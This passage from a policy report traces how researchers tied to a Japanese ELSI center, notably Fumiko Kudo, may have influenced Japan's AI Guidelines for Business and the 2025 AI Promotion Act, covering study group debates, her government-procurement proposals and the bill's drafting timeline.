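The center's ties with NEC also affect how much weight that campus assessment deserves. One of its eight authors, Takanori Tanaka, was the NEC employee on secondment, and his field was face recognition. He presumably knew the technology well, but NEC sells it.

The center worked with Mercari on ethical principles for AI. In *Addressing trade-offs in co-designing principles for ethical AI* (*AI and Ethics*, May 2024), Katirai and Nagato described the trade-offs involved. A month earlier, the partners had published an ELSI NOTE about a new application form for ethics review at Mercari's research arm. A company can use such a form to apply its principles, because researchers have to explain their plans before they start. Both publications came too late to influence the December 2023 public draft, although the work behind them had begun earlier.

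The Mitsubishi Electric project on the risks of generative AI began in May 2024, after version 1.0 of the guidelines was finished. Its subject is close to what the guidelines expect of a company, but the center's report for that year lists no publication from it. The visible result is a talk a Mitsubishi Electric expert gave at the center's forum in January 2025 on governance and ELSI risks in the use of generative AI. The NTT project started two months after Mitsubishi Electric's and had already led to two conference presentations by February 2025, on assessing risks in data-sharing systems.

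The center's commission from Dentsu also led to work on AI principles. By March 2025, its researchers were reviewing an AI ethics policy that Persol Career was drafting. Persol Career is a recruitment company, similar to the business in the guidelines' main example.

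## The AI Promotion Act of 2025

Three months after issuing the AI Guidelines for Business, the government set up the AI Institutional Study Group, an expert group, to consider whether Japan also needed a law. It met from August 2024 to February 2025, and its 14 members included Fumiko Kudo, a specially appointed associate professor at the center. Her influence is easier to test than Fukuda's on the guidelines because she left a signed paper with specific proposals.

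### What the Act does

Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. The Cabinet Office's summary of the Act gives two reasons for it: Japan lags in developing and using AI, and many Japanese people are uneasy about the technology.

The Act creates an AI Strategy Headquarters, led by the prime minister and made up of all the ministers. The headquarters prepares a basic plan for government policy on AI research and use. Under Article 13, the government must also produce a guideline on the proper development and use of AI, in line with international norms. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights or interests, and give companies guidance and advice.

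The Act places duties on national and local government, research institutions, businesses and citizens. Businesses must cooperate with the government's measures, but the Act has no penalties, so a company that refuses risks little more than one that ignores the guidelines. Criminal law and industry-specific laws still apply, with their own penalties. Kishimoto wrote of the personal information law that a vague legal standard leaves companies to assess the risks themselves. He was not writing about the AI bill, but his point also fits the duty to cooperate.

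### The study group

The draft decision that founded the group closed its meetings to the public and made the Cabinet Office its secretariat. Its members included academics, lawyers, a consumer adviser and people from Fujitsu, NTT and the business federation Keidanren. Yutaka Matsuo chaired both this group and its parent body, the AI Strategy Council.

In February 2024, the lawyers Keiji Tonomura and Atsushi Okada and the law professor Naoto Ikegai helped write a draft on legal governance of AI for a project team of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP). The draft discussed whether Japan should regulate the most powerful models by law. Tonomura and Ikegai then joined the study group, and Okada attended as a member of the AI Strategy Council.

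Prime Minister Fumio Kishida closed the first meeting, on 2 August 2024, with four principles for the group's work. As the Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第11回）・AI制度研究会（第1回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024) records, he wanted Japan to:

- deal with risks while promoting innovation
- keep the rules flexible enough for fast changes in technology and business
- make them work with other countries' rules and follow international guidelines
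- ensure that the government itself buys and uses AI properly

Kudo attended that meeting, both September meetings, both meetings on 26 December and the last one, on 4 February 2025. The minutes name the chair, the ministers and the invited speakers but do not attribute comments to individual members, so only signed papers show what a particular member thought.

### The argument over binding rules

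Another researcher with ties to the center had argued for legislation before the group existed. Hiroyuki Sanbe, the lawyer and guest professor who sat on MIC's AI governance group, spoke to a business federation, the Japan Association of New Economy, in February 2023. In his slides, *EU・米国・中国におけるAI規制の動きとIT企業に求められる対応*, Sanbe (2023) pointed out that the EU, the US and Canada had all produced AI bills and that the American and European bills were similar. Some people in Japan had urged soft law on the EU without making the same case to the US. He asked whether Japan would join the main democracies, which were heading the same way, or go its own way. He also asked the audience to imagine a company selling today's self-driving cars and one of them hitting a pedestrian or a cyclist. The headline of his *Nikkei* interview in September 2024 was still a call for urgency.

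The comparison with other democracies soon looked weaker. In the Cabinet Office's *第3回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024), Naohiro Furukawa, a lawyer at the AI company ABEJA, tells the group that people are wrong to think the US is moving towards legal regulation, and that American state laws are not working very well. The car example is stronger, but it mainly supports rules for cars, and most people who preferred soft law already accepted rules for particular industries.

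Furukawa argued that the risk of an AI system depends on what people use it for, so laws for each field, plus guidelines, would be enough, provided the government clarified how existing laws apply to AI. Furukawa also considered it premature to regulate large general-purpose models because nobody had agreed on what to require of them. Shuhei Fujimura of Preferred Networks, another Japanese AI company, thought most companies would behave responsibly to protect their reputations. He warned that if Japan began with strict rules and relaxed them later, its developers would never catch up.

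Two days later the group heard from larger companies, according to the Cabinet Office's *第4回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024). NTT wanted guidelines first, with laws to follow where actual harm showed a need. Google also preferred to build on existing laws and fill the gaps. Microsoft wanted more regulation of the riskiest models. Their developers would have to notify the government, and the companies supplying the computing power would need a license, so that someone could check that the developers had given notice.

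The best evidence against relying on soft law came from a member of the group at the first meeting, who said that foreign companies changed the subject when told that the AI Guidelines for Business carried no penalties. The same member said that the major companies followed soft law anyway. On 26 December, another member argued that a first law with penalties would make everyone fixate on the details of each duty, and that a flexible law suited a fast-changing technology better.

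The Act follows the second view. Although it is a statute, it does not resemble the EU's, which according to the LDP draft carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Japan Association of New Economy, which hosted Sanbe in 2023, does not seem to have wanted an EU-style law either. In January 2025 it welcomed the study group's emphasis on promoting innovation, while agreeing that better safety was urgent because many companies were nervous about using AI.

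### Kudo's paper on government buying

On 26 December 2024, Kudo submitted a paper on government procurement and use of AI. It has 18 slides, ten of which are appendices. It first quotes Kishida's four principles, then turns to the fourth.

Kudo's first argument is about the government's purchasing power. Public procurement is worth about 10–15% of GDP in OECD countries, and governments already use it to pursue other aims, such as protecting the environment or helping small companies. If a ministry puts safeguards into its request for proposals, any company that wants the contract has to meet them. Kudo suggests that such requests, and assessment schemes like the one Japan uses for the security of government IT systems, could serve as benchmarks or soft law for the wider market. This gives the government influence without a new regulation, though only over companies that want its business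 or whose customers copy its requirements.

Kudo then separates the risks from before and after generative AI. The older worry was profiling, for example when officials use AI to screen immigrants or allocate nursery places. A biased system could treat people unfairly, and it might be impossible to explain its decisions. With chatbots and automatic translation, the main worries are false information and leaks of confidential data. She adds that a government can adopt AI too slowly, depend too much on foreign services or get too close to a particular supplier.

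Most of the paper describes what other governments had done.

| Government | Measure | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2019 | Directive on automated decisions | Officials fill in a questionnaire, and the score puts the system at one of four levels of impact, each with its own safeguards; the results go online |
| UK, 2021 | Standard for recording algorithms | Departments write a summary for the public and a technical description for specialists |
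| California, 2024 | Guidelines for buying generative AI | They also cover purchases in which AI is only a minor or unplanned part of the product |
| US, 2024 | Guidance for federal agencies | Agencies must have safeguards by 1 December 2024 for AI that could affect rights or safety, and publish a yearly list of such uses |

The Canadian directive took effect in April 2019, about six months after researchers at the University of Toronto criticized a trial of AI for processing immigration applications. Kudo also includes the World Economic Forum's 2020 guidelines on buying AI, a subject closely related to her earlier job at the Forum's center in Japan. She notes that the coming change of president made the future of the American measures uncertain.

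Kudo credits Japan with acting fairly early on security risks and makes three proposals:

1. rules for responsible government use of AI, written with specific uses in mind
2. rules for responding to incidents
3. an overall design for using government purchases of all kinds, not only AI, to promote innovation

An appendix explains the third. Japan's public accounting law sets out procedures for buying but has no system for using purchases to promote innovation, which it leaves to guidelines. Kudo wants a comprehensive system that also provides for reporting, audits and controls.

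### What became of the proposals

The first proposal was already government policy. On 2 August, nearly five months before Kudo's paper, the economy minister said METI was discussing government procurement and use of AI with the Digital Agency. The agency had published a guidebook in May on the risks of text-generating AI and was working out which risks and quality requirements mattered when ministries bought AI.

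In December 2024, the study group received Kudo's paper at a meeting that began at 8:30 a.m., and a joint meeting with the AI Strategy Council followed at 10:00. The Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024) contains written statements from the digital minister and a METI official promising the planned guideline on government procurement and use of AI by spring 2025. They must have written these before the meeting. Shigeru Ishiba, who had succeeded Kishida as prime minister, confirmed the guideline in his closing remarks. Even a close match between the guideline and Kudo's first proposal would therefore be weak evidence that it came from her paper.

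Kudo may have pressed the point earlier. After Kishida left the August meeting, a member said that procurement lay between hard and soft law and was an easy place to start because it concerned the government's own conduct. The member added that buying generative AI had received less attention than buying face recognition. These remarks resemble the argument of Kudo's paper, but the minutes do not name the speaker, and someone had already asked for guidelines on government procurement before Kishida spoke.

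Her second proposal has only a partial match. The Cabinet Office's *第5回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024) shows that officials presented their draft report at the same meeting as Kudo's paper. The draft already called for a legal basis for the state to investigate serious AI incidents. But it was mainly about incidents in society at large, while Kudo wrote about the government's own use of AI.

The third proposal is the most distinctive, so it is the best test of her influence. It is not among the measures in the Cabinet Office's summary of the Act. The Act's drafters did want ministries to use more AI, but for a different reason. They hoped visible examples would persuade companies and the public to use it too.

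The report did not move towards her proposals after the public consultation either. According to the Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025), the main changes included more examples of risks and of the laws that apply to them, a mention of labeling AI-generated content, and a passage on retraining workers. None of the listed changes concerns procurement.

A comparison with Chuo University suggests how hard it is to trace any one member's influence. Susumu Hirano, the Chuo dean who led MIC's AI governance group, submitted a paper on the same day as Kudo. He wanted ministries to check whether employers who use AI to choose recruits obey existing law, and he questioned whether software can read emotions from faces at all. The final report added labor law to its list of relevant laws. This addition fits Hirano's concern better than any of the final changes fits Kudo's, but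 officials presented it as a response to public comments. Osamu Sudo, director of the Chuo ELSI Center, also spoke to the group as an invited expert in September.

### A bill already drafted

The Cabinet Office, which also ran the study group's secretariat, wrote the bill while the group was still at work. A Japanese lawyer's website has copies of the office's drafting papers for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which checks government bills.

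| Date | Study group | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2024 | First meeting; Kishida's four principles | |
| 23 August–12 September | Three hearings | |
| November | | First drafting paper |
| December | | Second paper, aiming for cabinet approval in late February |
| 26 December | Draft report and Kudo's paper; Ishiba asks for a bill | |
| 20 January 2025 | Public comment period still open | Officials answer questions about wording |
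| 4 February | Group approves the report | |
| 28 May | | Parliament passes the Act |

The November paper already has the bill's title and its four basic principles: keeping Japan able to develop AI and compete, treating research and use as one process, ensuring transparency and proper conduct, and cooperating internationally. It provides for a headquarters under the prime minister, a national strategy, a guideline based on the Hiroshima AI Process and the AI Guidelines for Business, and more use of AI by ministries. It also outlines 28 articles, modeled on a 2014 law on health and medical strategy. The headquarters and the strategy still have placeholder names.

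In the December paper, the strategy is now called the "basic plan" and the headquarters has its final name. To justify creating the headquarters by law, officials cite Ishiba's 4 October speech to parliament, in which he promised stronger central direction of AI policy. Officials had therefore already written a stronger center for AI policy into the bill when the group discussed a draft report recommending one.

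The government later received 4,557 public comments, more than 4,000 of them from about 2,000 individuals, many of whom wrote about disinformation and regulation. Companies and other organizations mostly asked the government not to go too far with investigations and certification, and to stay consistent with other countries. Three days before the deadline, the Cabinet Office was answering questions about whether the bill should refer to measures "for" promoting AI or "concerning" it. In February officials told the group that the comments had not changed the substance of the report.

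Kudo's December paper is therefore very unlikely to have shaped the structure of the Act. The group's earlier work could still have influenced it. By November officials had attended four of the group's meetings, and they heard from about 15 outside experts and organizations in all. They may also have spoken to members privately. Some details of the bill may also have been undecided, since neither drafting paper's explanation of it mentions the duty of businesses to cooperate or the government's power to give them guidance.

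At the last meeting, members mostly discussed how the government would run the new system. One member wanted the headquarters to work with local governments and to publish its reasoning where possible, with an independent body auditing decisions that involved trade secrets or national security. Kudo's paper had also covered audits and local government, but the minutes again do not name the speaker.

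### Since the Act

Outside experts cannot join the AI Strategy Headquarters, because its members are all ministers. They can advise it through an expert panel, which was operating by November 2025. In May 2026, the LDP's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* called for a shift from debating how strict regulation should be to "designing trust".

The government's second basic plan followed in July 2026, and a panel on liability for AI followed in November. Liability had come up in the study group two years earlier, when Sudo called for clear rules on responsibility for harm caused by AI and a member argued that such rules would give companies a flexible incentive to reduce risks. Neither Kudo nor anyone else from the Osaka center is confirmed as a member of the expert panel or the liability panel.
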